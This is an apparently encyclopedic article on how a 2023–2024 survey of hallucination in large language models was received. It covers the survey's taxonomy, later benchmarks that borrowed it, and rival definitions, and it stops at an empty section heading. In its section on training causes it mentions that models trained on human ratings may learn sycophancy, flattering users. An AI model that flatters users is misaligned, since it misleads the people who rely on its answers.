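# Reception and influence of the hallucination survey by Lei Huang, Bing Qin and colleagues

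## What the survey proposed

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. ChatGPT and similar assistants are large language models trained further to follow instructions. The facts a model can produce without help come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call these stored facts its parametric knowledge. Training rewards likely continuations, which can be false. A model with little information about a minor chemist may still invent a birthplace and a list of papers and present them in confident prose. Researchers use the term hallucination for text that reads as plausible but is false or unsupported. They disagree about how to define it more exactly, particularly about what the text has to agree with.

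Lei Huang, Bing Qin and nine colleagues at Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei made one of the most cited attempts to organize the subject. They posted the first version of *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models: Principles, Taxonomy, Challenges, and Open Questions* on 9 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and a heavily revised version on 19 November 2024. *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* published it online on 24 January 2025. Huang is the first author and Xiaocheng Feng the corresponding author. Qin is tenth of the eleven, a position that usually goes to a senior member of the laboratory in computer science, so it makes sense to credit the survey to the group.

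### The older division

The term "hallucination" came to language research from computer vision, where it had a fairly positive sense because a program that "hallucinated" detail could sharpen a blurred image. By 2022, it meant a fault. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined it as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source content provided. Ji and colleagues had in mind systems that summarised articles, translated sentences or turned tables into prose, where the source is a definite input against which a reader can check the output.

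Huang, Qin and colleagues adopted an earlier division of hallucinations into two types. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the US regulator's approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. Extrinsic hallucination adds something the source can neither confirm nor refute, as when the summary of the same article mentions that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. The test can be mechanical, as another of their examples shows. A hotel-booking system receives a record containing only the name Pickwick Hotel and a moderate price range. It hallucinates intrinsically if it writes that the hotel is expensive, and extrinsically if it writes that the hotel is in San Diego, even though that may well be true.

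Ji and colleagues wrote that extrinsic hallucination is not always an error, and that correct background knowledge can make a text more informative. Most researchers were still wary of it because readers cannot check the added information against the source.

The scheme depends on knowing what the source is, which already varied by task in 2022. In summarisation the source is the article, and in dialogue it is the conversation so far, sometimes with reference sentences. For systems that answer questions at length, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of the source and noted that the literature mostly used world knowledge. This is a large concession, because if the source is everything known about the world, contradicting it just means being false.

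General-purpose assistants made this awkward case the normal one, since someone who asks a chatbot who invented the telephone supplies no document. Huang and colleagues replaced the old pair of categories because people now used a single model for many kinds of work, which task-specific categories no longer covered, and because most of the errors users met were factual. They also wanted a category for failures to do what the user had asked, which matter more in a tool built to take instructions.

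Others had reached similar views at about the same time. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a rival survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues, sorts hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, the model's earlier text or world knowledge. It also distinguishes hallucination in large models from the earlier, task-specific problem. Zhang et al. pointed to the models' versatility, which makes hallucination harder to evaluate and fix, and to training sets of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web, which are too large to clean by hand. A month before Huang's group posted their survey, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reported that researchers working on large models already used the word only for false statements and unverifiable inventions, and no longer for true statements that went beyond the source.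 It also cited a finding that intrinsic hallucination was rare in ChatGPT and extrinsic hallucination more common. That finding concerns an early ChatGPT and is weak evidence about models in general, but it helps explain why a scheme that reserved one of its two categories for contradicting a source looked out of date in 2023.

### The new taxonomy

Huang and colleagues first divide hallucinations into two types, factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination is output that does not match the real world. A faithfulness hallucination is output that does not match the user's request, the material the user supplied, or other parts of the same output. The categories below come from the 2024 version of the survey.

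Factuality hallucination has two branches. In factual contradiction, the model's statement conflicts with reliable information that exists. The group subdivided this branch by which part of the statement is wrong. An entity error names the wrong person or thing, as when a model asked who invented the telephone names Thomas Edison instead of the standard answer, Alexander Graham Bell. A relation error misstates how two things are connected. The group's example is the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, when he only improved on existing designs. These subtypes can overlap. "Edison invented the telephone" also joins two real entities by a false relation, so someone labelling examples could file either sentence under either heading, depending on which word they chose to correct.

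The other branch, factual fabrication, covers claims that available evidence cannot settle. Its first subtype is unverifiability. In the survey's example, a model asked about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower replies that the work drove the Parisian tiger to extinction. No such animal ever existed, so the label is slightly odd for a claim that is simply false, but Huang and colleagues seem to have chosen it because there is no record of the animal to check the claim against. The second subtype is overclaim, in which a model presents as generally accepted something that is at best one person's opinion. In the example, the model says the tower's construction is widely recognised for having sparked the global green architecture movement.

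Faithfulness hallucination has three types:

- Instruction inconsistency. The user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris. The answer is true, and it is not what the user wanted. The authors confined this type to unintended departures from harmless requests, so a refusal on safety grounds does not count.
- Context inconsistency. The user supplies a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in a mountain range. This is the old intrinsic hallucination under another name.
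- Logical inconsistency. The model sets out to solve 2x + 3 = 11, correctly subtracts 3 to get 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and announces that x = 3. The last line conflicts with the line above it, and no outside source is needed to see that.

Ji and colleagues had already drawn the survey's top-level distinction between faithfulness, meaning consistency with the source, and factuality, meaning consistency with world knowledge. They had taken it from earlier research on summarisation, and they counted only failures of faithfulness as hallucination. Huang and colleagues counted failures of either kind, and they widened faithfulness to include consistency with the user's instructions and within the model's own reasoning. This was useful, and I think it mattered more in practice than any of the subtypes, because the same terms could describe both a chatbot's false biography and a bad summary.

 

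The older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination remained in use alongside the survey's new categories. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a later survey that uses both schemes, treats factuality hallucination as something that may be intrinsic or extrinsic. This works if world knowledge is taken as the source. The claim about Edison's telephone is then intrinsic because it contradicts the source, and the one about the Parisian tiger is extrinsic because it goes beyond it. Additions that are true but unsupported are harder to classify. If a summary mentions a real vaccine trial that the article left out, it contains no factual error, and whether it counts as context inconsistency depends on how strictly one reads "consistent".

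### Causes and remedies

The survey traces hallucination to a model's data, its training, and inference, when the model produces an answer.

One source of problems in the data is falsehoods and social biases in the training text, which a model can reproduce. The model also lacks facts that appear too rarely for it to learn, are newer than the training data, or are in copyrighted works that developers could not use. The 2024 version adds a problem with the examples that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. If those examples contain facts the model had not already learned, training on them can encourage it to make claims that what it has learned does not support.

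Training can also contribute to hallucinations. During the first and longest phase, the model predicts each word from genuine text, but in use it predicts from words it has just written, so an early mistake can lead to more. Later phases teach it to answer questions, often with few examples of declining, so it will answer even when it lacks the knowledge. People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter them, a behavior known as sycophancy.

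At inference, most systems choose each word partly at random, which makes the output more varied but somewhat less accurate. A model can also attend too much to its own recent sentences and too little to the user's document. The survey lists a technical limit called the softmax bottleneck. The final layer, which converts the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next word, cannot express every pattern of probabilities that language requires. Finally, a model may fail to reason with a fact it has learned. For example, a model that has learned that A is B may be unable to answer when asked what B is.

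Huang and colleagues then matched remedies to these causes. For bad data, they discussed filtering. For missing knowledge, they discussed model editing, which changes particular facts in the weights, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model to answer from. For faults in training, they discussed changing the training objective and improving the preference data. For inference, they discussed changing how the model chooses words, such as by reducing the randomness as a sentence goes on, or by favouring words whose probability rises when the supplied document is included in the input.

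Huang and colleagues named this pairing of causes with remedies as a difference from earlier surveys, but the difference is one of degree. Ji and colleagues had already divided the contributors to hallucination into data and training and inference, and had sorted the remedies in nearly the same way. The main data problem they identified was a mismatch between source and target. For example, a model trained on summaries containing facts absent from the articles learns to add facts. That diagnosis fits a summarising system much better than a model trained on the open web, and Huang's group had a far longer list of causes. Their matching organises other people's results. They ran no experiment to find what share of hallucinations each cause produces, and some placements are debatable. For example, they list retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a remedy for data problems, although it leaves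 the training data unchanged and acts only when the model answers.

### What changed between the versions

The revision of November 2024 kept the overall plan and altered a good deal inside it.

| | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict with known facts | "Factual inconsistency", without subtypes; Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon | "Factual contradiction", split into entity and relation errors; Edison |
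| Claims without evidence | "Factual fabrication", without subtypes; unicorns in Atlantis | Same name, split into unverifiability and overclaim; the Parisian tiger |
| Causes in the data | Flawed sources, and poor use of the knowledge in them | Misinformation and bias, gaps in knowledge, poor instruction data |
| Causes at inference | Random sampling and weak representations | Decoding strategy, over-confidence, softmax bottleneck, reasoning failure |
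| Retrieval | A remedy, and one item in a list of challenges | A remedy, and the subject of a separate chapter on its failures |
| Last chapter before the conclusion | Challenges and open questions | Future directions |

The separate chapter on retrieval was new in 2024, but the 2023 version already included a warning that RAG systems hallucinate too. The chapter divides the failures into those of the search and those of the model that reads the results. The change from "factual inconsistency" in the first version to "factual contradiction" in the second matters for tracing the survey's influence, because the term a paper uses may indicate which version it follows.

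The published title still includes "open questions", but the 2023 version phrased them as questions. These included whether a model can repair faulty reasoning by reviewing its own answers, whether researchers can accurately locate a model's knowledge boundary (the limit of what it can answer from knowledge stored in its parameters), and how developers should balance truthfulness against creativity, since a novelist may want invention and a doctor does not. The 2024 version kept the knowledge boundary as a research direction, alongside the problem of models that take images as input and describe things the picture does not contain. Its new chapter adds the question of why a model using retrieval sometimes answers wrongly even when it has the right document.

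## Citation counts and use in later benchmarks and surveys

On 21 June 2026, seventeen months after publication, the survey's journal version had 1,556 citations in Crossref, which counts them from the reference lists that publishers send it. OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, listed 1,519 in a record saved the same day. Scopus, a commercial index that covers a more selective list of journals and conferences, listed 818 in an undated count that is probably from 2026.

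Differences in coverage and date explain part of the spread. The survey also circulated as a preprint for fourteen months before the journal published it, and some papers still cite that version. An index may add those citations to the journal article's total, record them separately or lose them. Reference lists are also inconsistent. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) cites the preprint, while *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) lists the journal article twice. Both papers present benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Both are also preprints, and most preprints' reference lists never reach Crossref. The totals for the journal version therefore probably understate how many papers cite either version of the survey.

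OpenAlex also gives the survey a field-weighted citation impact of about 457. This ratio divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same type, year and subfield, so an average paper scores 1. Dividing the survey's 1,519 citations by 457 gives an expected count of roughly 3.3, which is low because most recent papers have hardly any citations yet. The ratio also depends on how OpenAlex's software classifies a paper, and it classifies this one partly under ferroelectric devices, an unrelated branch of electronics. Researchers clearly cite the survey far more than a typical paper of its age, but the ratio is too unreliable to support a more precise comparison.

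Surveys also attract citations because they are a convenient reference for anyone who opens a paper by remarking that language models hallucinate. Such a citation adds as much to the total as one from a paper that builds its whole dataset on the survey's categories.

### Shared terms and passing citations

A later paper's use of the words "factuality" and "faithfulness" is poor evidence by itself that the survey influenced it. In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) test models that answer questions about videos. They divide hallucinations into failures of faithfulness, which contradict the video, and failures of factuality, which contradict world knowledge. This looks like the survey's top-level split applied to video, but they do not cite the survey. They may have picked up the terms from it indirectly, but they could as easily have found them in Ji and colleagues' survey or the older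 work behind it.

Huang and colleagues classified errors that a model introduces, but the INFACT categories also cover errors in a video that the model is supposed to notice. The factuality items among INFACT's 9,800 questions include generated videos in which objects defy gravity, and instructional videos with the steps shuffled, where the model has to judge whether the procedure is correct.

Cherif cites the survey only in passing, alongside Ji and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, to support the statement that researchers have described hallucination along several dimensions. Cherif then divides hallucination into factual, faithfulness and instruction hallucination. The first two classes match the survey's main categories. The third covers output in the wrong format, ignored length limits and unanswered parts of a question, which would all fall under instruction inconsistency, a type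 of faithfulness hallucination in the survey. For this class Cherif cites a separate paper on measuring how well models follow instructions.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A program can check a length limit by counting words, but checking a summary against an article requires comparing their meanings, so the two failures call for different detectors. The HalluScan experiments cannot confirm this, however. Cherif compared six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models, and labelled each answer by automatically matching it against the accepted answers in three existing question sets. These labels show only whether an answer was right or wrong and do not separate failures to follow instructions from factual mistakes, so the paper's scoring does not use the third class in its taxonomy.

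The paper is also careless about the distinction between faithfulness and factuality. It describes FELM, an older benchmark, as a test of faithfulness and misstates its title to match. The actual title contains the word "factuality", and Bekhouche and colleagues give it correctly.

### Borrowed definitions in HalluScore

For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) collected 827 questions in Arabic, put them to 17 models and had people grade the answers. They credit the survey for the two definitions used in the grading, which are that a factuality hallucination contradicts verifiable knowledge and a faithfulness hallucination fails to adhere to the context.

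Alansari and Luqman adjusted the second definition because the models in HalluScore receive no document. They took the context to be the prompt, meaning the question and the role assigned to the model, so an answer that misinterprets the question counts as unfaithful. This is close to what the survey calls instruction inconsistency, which it illustrates with a model that answers a question the user wanted translated. But one of the survey's three types of faithfulness hallucination, conflict with a passage the user has supplied, cannot occur in HalluScore.

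They also took confidence into account, so annotators recorded a wrong answer as an error and not a hallucination if it was hedged. The survey's definition of factuality hallucination has no such exemption. The exemption has some merit, since a user can discount a hedged answer, but it means that two models with equally false answers can receive different hallucination rates.

| Model | Factual hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination |
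| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (lowest factual rate) | 25.15% | 0.73% |
| GPT-4o | 41.23% | 0.85% |
| Allam (Arabic model) | 68.68% | 3.87% |
| Noon (Arabic model, highest on both) | 85.01% | 13.30% |

The test's design makes factual errors common in these figures and faithfulness errors rare. With no source text to contradict, a model has few ways to be unfaithful. Alansari and Luqman also began with 1,500 questions, dropped 347 for quality reasons and ran the 17 models on the rest. They kept only the 327 questions on which at least three models had hallucinated, then wrote 500 more of the kinds that had caused trouble. The results are useful for comparing models on hard Arabic questions, but they provide very little evidence of how hallucinations in ordinary use divide between the survey's two categories.

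### The categories as dataset labels

Among these benchmarks, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) uses the survey most heavily. Developers often use one language model to check the output of another, which is slow and expensive at scale. A decision model is a cheaper kind of checker that chooses among verdicts fixed in advance and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether such models can detect hallucinations, and whether the answer depends on the type of hallucination. Their five labels are the survey's two branches of factuality hallucination and its three types of faithfulness hallucination, and they state that their definitions follow the survey.

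Liu and colleagues took six existing datasets and, without annotating anything themselves, converted their labels into yes-or-no labels for the survey's categories. In FAVABench, for example, human annotators had marked errors in chatbot answers with six tags. Liu and colleagues put the tags for entity, relation and contradictory errors under factual contradiction. They put the tags for invented, unverifiable and subjective claims under factual fabrication, using the "subjective" tag for what the survey calls overclaim. The resulting 9,852 test items come from 8,460 distinct records, because some answers are used in both factuality tests.

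The table gives each test's sources and the balanced accuracy of the best decision model and of gpt-6-sol, an ordinary text-generating model from OpenAI. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated items that a judge flags and the share of clean items that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%.

| Survey category | Source datasets | Items | Best decision model | gpt-6-sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
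| Factual contradiction | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,621 | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,616 | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Context inconsistency | RAGTruth | 2,675 | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | ContraDoc, ROSCOE | 1,646 | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Instruction inconsistency | IF-RewardBench | 2,294 | 71.1% | 78.9% |

The decision models cost 0.5% to 10% as much per item as gpt-6-sol. They match it or come close on the first three categories but fall behind on logic and instructions. Liu and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which the strongest decision model passes the items it is least sure of to a second model and, if necessary, a third. This brought balanced accuracy to 82% to 85% on the first three categories, at 1% to 3% of the cost of gpt-6-sol. It did not improve accuracy on logical inconsistency, and improved it by less than a point on instructions.

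To run their tests, Liu and colleagues had to settle questions that the survey leaves open. One was how to treat a summary that adds a true fact missing from the article. They instruct the judge to count any claim the source does not support, even a true one, as context inconsistency. They also had to decide how broadly to apply the term "hallucination". In one of their examples, a user asks what concentration of particles is bad for biosensors and forbids any whitespace in the output. The model replies with spaces between the words, and the benchmark counts this as a hallucination. The survey's definition of instruction inconsistency does seem to allow this, though few people outside the field would use the word that way.

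Factual contradiction poses its own difficulty because facts change. In the benchmark's example, a chatbot says that 19 countries use the euro, and the annotation gives the correct number as 20. Bulgaria became the twenty-first in January 2026, so both numbers are now wrong.

If judges really find some of the survey's categories harder than others, that would be modest evidence that the categories mark real differences. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the datasets make this hard to determine. Two of the categories are each tested on only one dataset, so a low score may reflect the category or the dataset. Contradiction and fabrication are easier to compare because the same two datasets cover both. On HADTest, all six judges did better on fabrication, by 12 to 18 points. On FAVABench there was no consistent gap, and the decision model with the largest gap on HADTest did slightly worse on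 fabrication. HADTest's errors are also artificial, since GPT-4o inserted a single mistake into each faulty answer. Such mistakes may be easy to spot for reasons that have little to do with the survey's distinction.

Here the survey supplied common headings for datasets whose makers had each defined errors differently. Liu and colleagues could have built five tests without it, but they would have had to invent and defend their own headings. They warn that some of the translated labels may not fit. For example, ROSCOE's label for contradictory reasoning also covers reasoning that is merely incoherent.

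### The same names with different contents

HalluTruthQA-4K contains 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, each with an answer from Fanar, an Arabic-centred model. Experts marked the exact words that were wrong, 2,419 passages in all, and the paper sorts the errors into five broad types. Four have the same names as in the survey's revised version: factual contradiction, factual fabrication, context inconsistency and logical inconsistency. The fifth covers nonsensical or irrelevant answers.

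Bekhouche and colleagues cite the survey for the meaning of hallucination and for its causes, but present the five types as their own classification of the errors they observed in Fanar's answers. Four of the names are identical to the survey's, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as "factual contradiction" entered the survey only in the 2024 revision and appears in the journal version they cite. The names may have come through an earlier, smaller edition of the benchmark, but either way they seem to derive from the survey, which the paper does not credit for them. The case of INFACT is a reason not to infer too much from shared terms, but INFACT shares only two widely used terms with the survey, while this paper shares four fairly specific ones.

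Bekhouche and colleagues use the survey's term "context inconsistency" differently. In the survey, it means conflict with material that the user supplied. Fanar received only a question, so they apply the term to claims with faulty evidence, such as a wrong citation or a statement credited to the wrong authority. One question asks which verses of the Qur'an mention shipbuilding and which prophet practised it. The correct answer is Noah, but Fanar named Moses and gave the wrong verses. The paper classes this as context inconsistency, though under the survey's definitions it is a factual contradiction.

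The category of logical inconsistency has widened similarly and now includes any answer that states the opposite of the verified one, even if the answer doesn't contradict itself.

Context inconsistency accounts for 27.4% of the marked errors in HalluTruthQA-4K and 60.9% of those on Islamic knowledge. Liu and colleagues' benchmark uses the same label for answers that depart from a document given to the model, so combining the two sets of figures would mix those errors with citation mistakes made from memory. The labels are fairly consistent within the Arabic benchmark, where experts and reviewers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on the broad type (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, the reviewers were checking records that an expert had already annotated, which tends to raise agreement.

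### Accounts of causes in later surveys

Later surveys have also adopted Huang and colleagues' split between factuality and faithfulness, and some cite them on why models hallucinate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a broad survey from February 2026, does both, crediting the group with dividing the causes of hallucination into model-driven and knowledge-driven ones.

The survey groups the causes of hallucination under three headings, for data, training and inference. A summariser could reduce these to two by treating data as knowledge and the other two as the model, but a developer could not tell from the label "model-driven" whether to change the training or the way the finished model generates text. Some causes would also fit under both headings, such as instruction examples that contain facts new to the model, which the survey lists under data.

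Alansari and Luqman follow Huang's survey more closely. In HalluScore, they trace hallucination to data collection, fine-tuning and inference, and they mention random sampling and the softmax layer, both of which Huang's survey discusses. Their one notable change is to write "fine-tuning" where Huang's survey has "training", which leaves out pre-training, the first and longest phase. Alansari and Luqman also wrote *Large Language Models Hallucination*, the 2025 survey that Bekhouche and colleagues cite together with Huang's when they discuss causes.

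## Rival definitions and tests of the categories

Several groups have rejected the survey's categories or defined them differently. They disagree about what a model's output has to match and whether an answer that expresses uncertainty can be a hallucination.

### Conflict with the input, earlier output or facts

The nearest alternative comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose survey appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in December 2025. They illustrate their three types of conflict with examples:

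- Input-conflicting. A user asks for a summary of a passage about "my friend Hill", and the model calls the friend Lucas.
- Context-conflicting. A model describing the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver and later switches to Stern, his predecessor.
- Fact-conflicting. A user asks who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was, and the model names the wrong queen.

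Zhang and colleagues concentrated on conflicts with fact, partly because these do the most damage in practice and partly because they are the hardest to judge. A summary can be checked against one article, but no single authority covers every question a user might ask. To keep the standard clear, they also counted all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting, and admitted that this gives awkward results. An idea for a research paper, for example, cannot be checked against world knowledge, so it would count as a hallucination, though few people would call it one.

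This scheme maps fairly easily onto the survey's. Input conflicts correspond to inconsistency with the user's instructions or material, and fact conflicts correspond to factuality hallucination. However, Zhang and colleagues use "context" to mean the model's own earlier text, while Huang, Qin and colleagues use it to mean material that the user supplied, so two papers that report rates of "context" hallucination may be counting different errors.

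### The training data as the standard

Both surveys use real-world knowledge as a standard. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that this conflates hallucination with factual error. They define a factual error as a mismatch with the world and a hallucination as a mismatch with what the model had access to, meaning its training data and the prompt. They work at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and three of them co-wrote the earlier 2022 survey whose categories Huang's group replaced.

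HalluLens keeps the terms "intrinsic hallucination" and "extrinsic hallucination" but redefines the second. Intrinsic hallucination is still output that is inconsistent with the text in the prompt. Extrinsic hallucination is now output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the prompt can neither support nor refute. The 2022 definition did not involve the training data, so older figures for extrinsic hallucination are not comparable with those in HalluLens.

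Under these definitions, a true statement can be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document saying that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where it says they were held, a model that answers Paris has hallucinated. A model that repeats a myth from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated, because a claim needs support from only some part of that data. For this reason, Bang and colleagues argued that TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, tests factuality and has little to do with hallucination.

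Their argument is partly about remedies. Supplying documents adds knowledge, while teaching a model to decline when it is unsure only prevents inventions. A developer therefore needs to know whether a benchmark has detected invention or a lack of knowledge.

They built three new tests of extrinsic hallucination, which generate fresh questions for each evaluation so that models cannot memorise the answers:

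- PreciseWikiQA asks 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, ranging from obscure to well known. It records how often a model refuses and how often it is wrong when it does answer.
- LongWiki uses 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph in reply. One language model breaks each reply into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist, such as an animal with a name spliced from two real ones or a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. The score is the share of cases in which the model goes along with the invention.

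Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since replaced these models, so the levels below are of historical interest, but the differences between models are still informative.

| Model | Refused short questions | Wrong when it answered | Correct, of all short questions | Supported claims in long answers | Accepted invented things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
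| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

GPT-4o answered about 43 of every 100 short questions wrong and 53 right, while the largest Llama model answered about 12 wrong and 32 right. Which model looks better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal, and a single hallucination rate would hide that judgment.

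The tests do not quite measure what the definition describes. Bang and colleagues could not search the training data of 13 models, so they assumed that all of them had trained on Wikipedia and marked answers against it. A wrong date that a model had picked up from some other website would therefore count as a hallucination on the test but not under the definition. In practice PreciseWikiQA tests factual accuracy on questions a model should be able to answer, and counts refusals separately. Bang and colleagues found that it ranks models in much the same order as SimpleQA, an existing factuality benchmark that draws about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia. Counting refusals separately is an improvement, but it doesn't depend on their definition of hallucination.

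### Only confident errors

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the model expresses no doubt. They argued that a plain falsehood gives readers no cue to check it, unlike "I don't know", which warns them.

They then sort errors by asking again. Suppose that a model gets a question wrong. The researchers put the question to it in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with several different instructions and several settings for how randomly it chooses words. There are three possible labels:

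- Semantic illusion: at least one attempt produces the right answer. The name comes from an experiment in which people say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, although they know that it was Noah.
- Expressed uncertainty: no attempt is right, but at least one admits doubt. This does not count as a hallucination.
- Confabulation: every attempt is wrong and none admits doubt.

Kim and colleagues reason that an illusion shows the model has the knowledge but failed to use it, so a better prompt may be enough. A confabulation suggests that the knowledge is missing or out of reach. The labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, which makes the test practical. More paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to illusion but never the reverse, so they treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on what the model cannot reach.

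This procedure labels questions, but the definition is about responses, so a label can be wrong for a particular response. Suppose a model answers a question with a confident falsehood. If it never answers that question correctly but expresses uncertainty under some other wording, the question is labeled expressed uncertainty and the falsehood is not counted as a hallucination. Conversely, if a model replies "I don't know" but answers a paraphrase correctly, the question is labeled a semantic illusion, although the reply contained nothing false.

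Kim and colleagues labelled the model's errors under two prompts, one that only asked for an answer and one that also invited the model to say that it did not know. With the second prompt, confabulations fell from 36% of the errors to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A better prompt can therefore help, but someone using the model without it would still have received the false answers.

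### An outdated answer under each definition

Bang and colleagues give an example that the schemes classify differently. After the 2024 Paris games, a user asks a model whose training data end in September 2023 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model replies that they were in Tokyo in 2021.

| Scheme | What the answer has to match | Verdict on "Tokyo" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ji and colleagues | The source text | Unclear, since the user supplied none |
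| Huang and colleagues | Real-world facts | Factuality hallucination, caused by the model's knowledge boundary |
| Zhang and colleagues | World knowledge | Fact-conflicting hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues | The training data and the prompt | A factual error but no hallucination |
| Kim and colleagues | The correct answer, unless the model admits doubt | Hallucination, most likely a confabulation |

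The last verdict is the least certain. Kim and colleagues list information missing after a training cutoff as one cause of confabulation. But if the model mentioned its cutoff date in response to some paraphrase of the question, the label would be "expressed uncertainty". The organisers chose Paris in 2017, so the training text would have named it as the next host. Some paraphrase might therefore draw out the right answer, which would make the error an "illusion".

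One argument for the real-world standard is that a user who wants to know about the latest Olympics can check the answer in seconds, while people outside the company usually cannot check it against the training data, because developers seldom release them. The word "latest" also refers to the day on which the user asks, so text that stops in 2023 cannot support the answer. The model could have described Tokyo as the latest Games in its training data. Bang and colleagues themselves write that a model should ideally recognise when a question needs newer knowledge than it has, and abstain.

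On the other side, the model's answer accurately reflected the information it had. Under the real-world standard, its hallucination rate rises whenever the world changes, even if the model stays the same. The Tokyo answer is also a different fault from inventing a stock list for the Storyhouse bookshop. Up-to-date documents would fix the Tokyo answer, but fixing the invented list requires a model that can detect when it has no information to give. Developers can't tell which fix they need from a benchmark that counts both faults together.

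The real-world standard seems the better choice for a definition that outsiders can apply. The distinction Bang and colleagues want to draw is mostly about cause, and Huang's group did include it in their account of causes, where they list facts newer than the training data among the gaps in a model's knowledge. The criticism is stronger against benchmarks that borrowed the term "factuality hallucination" and report a single rate for it without accounting for causes or refusals.

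Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, offer a way to state the disagreement precisely. They define hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of a world, in a form that the user can observe, and ask researchers to specify the reference world for every evaluation. The answer "Tokyo" is a hallucination if the reference is the world on the day of the question, but not if it is the world as the training data describe it. Specifying the reference would stop two papers from reporting opposite verdicts as though they had measured the same thing, though it doesn't settle which reference to choose.

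### How researchers use the word

Kim and colleagues also classified 91 papers on text models by their definition of hallucination. The papers all had "hallucination" in the title and were published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Hallucination meant a confident or plausible error in 35% of the papers, any factual error in 40%, unfaithfulness to a supplied text in 21%, and output that contradicts itself in 4%.

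Some of these classifications are debatable. Kim and colleagues put HalluLens among the papers that count any factual error as a hallucination, but Bang and colleagues wrote it to oppose that position. A few such mistakes would not change the broad picture.

They then surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. The sample is small, and "uncertainty" covered both doubt that a model states and doubt that researchers estimate from its workings. Nineteen of the 24 also chose the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it, as one of the most important ways to categorise hallucinations. The survey by Huang's group covers this under causes and does not use it to define its types.

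### Fourteen methods tested again

Kim and colleagues tested whether their labels make a practical difference by re-running 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and factual questions that the models had to answer from memory.

The clearest result is that methods corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations. Methods that estimate the model's uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of detected illusions and 3.9% of detected confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge were the only group to correct well above zero percent of detected confabulations, at about 20%, though they also corrected illusions more often.

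The detection results were less clear. Seven uncertainty-based detectors, which scored hallucination from 0 to 1, gave their highest average score, 0.61, to expressed uncertainty, which is not hallucination under this definition. Confabulations averaged 0.54 and illusions 0.43. When the labelling included the invitation to say "I don't know", the detectors missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining confabulations and 35.9% of illusions. The miss rate for confabulations varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular method. Signals from a model's internal state identified confabulations better than signals in its wording, as expected when the wording shows no doubt.

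The correction gap may be built into the labels. A question that a model gets wrong in every phrasing is probably harder, and most methods will do worse on harder questions. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original wording, and that the gap also appears for methods that do no rephrasing. This rules out the simplest kind of circularity, but not the effect of difficulty. Some illusions may also reflect lucky guesses, since models answered the typical one correctly in only 13% to 17% of paraphrases.

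Kim and colleagues' labels do at least predict which errors a simple remedy is likely to fix, whereas the survey's division of factuality hallucination into contradiction and fabrication does not. A wrong name for a king's mother is a contradiction whether the model never learned the right name or would give it if asked differently. On this point the evidence favours Kim and colleagues' scheme, but it has no bearing on faithfulness because none of the questions came with a document.

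### Labels that penalise true additions

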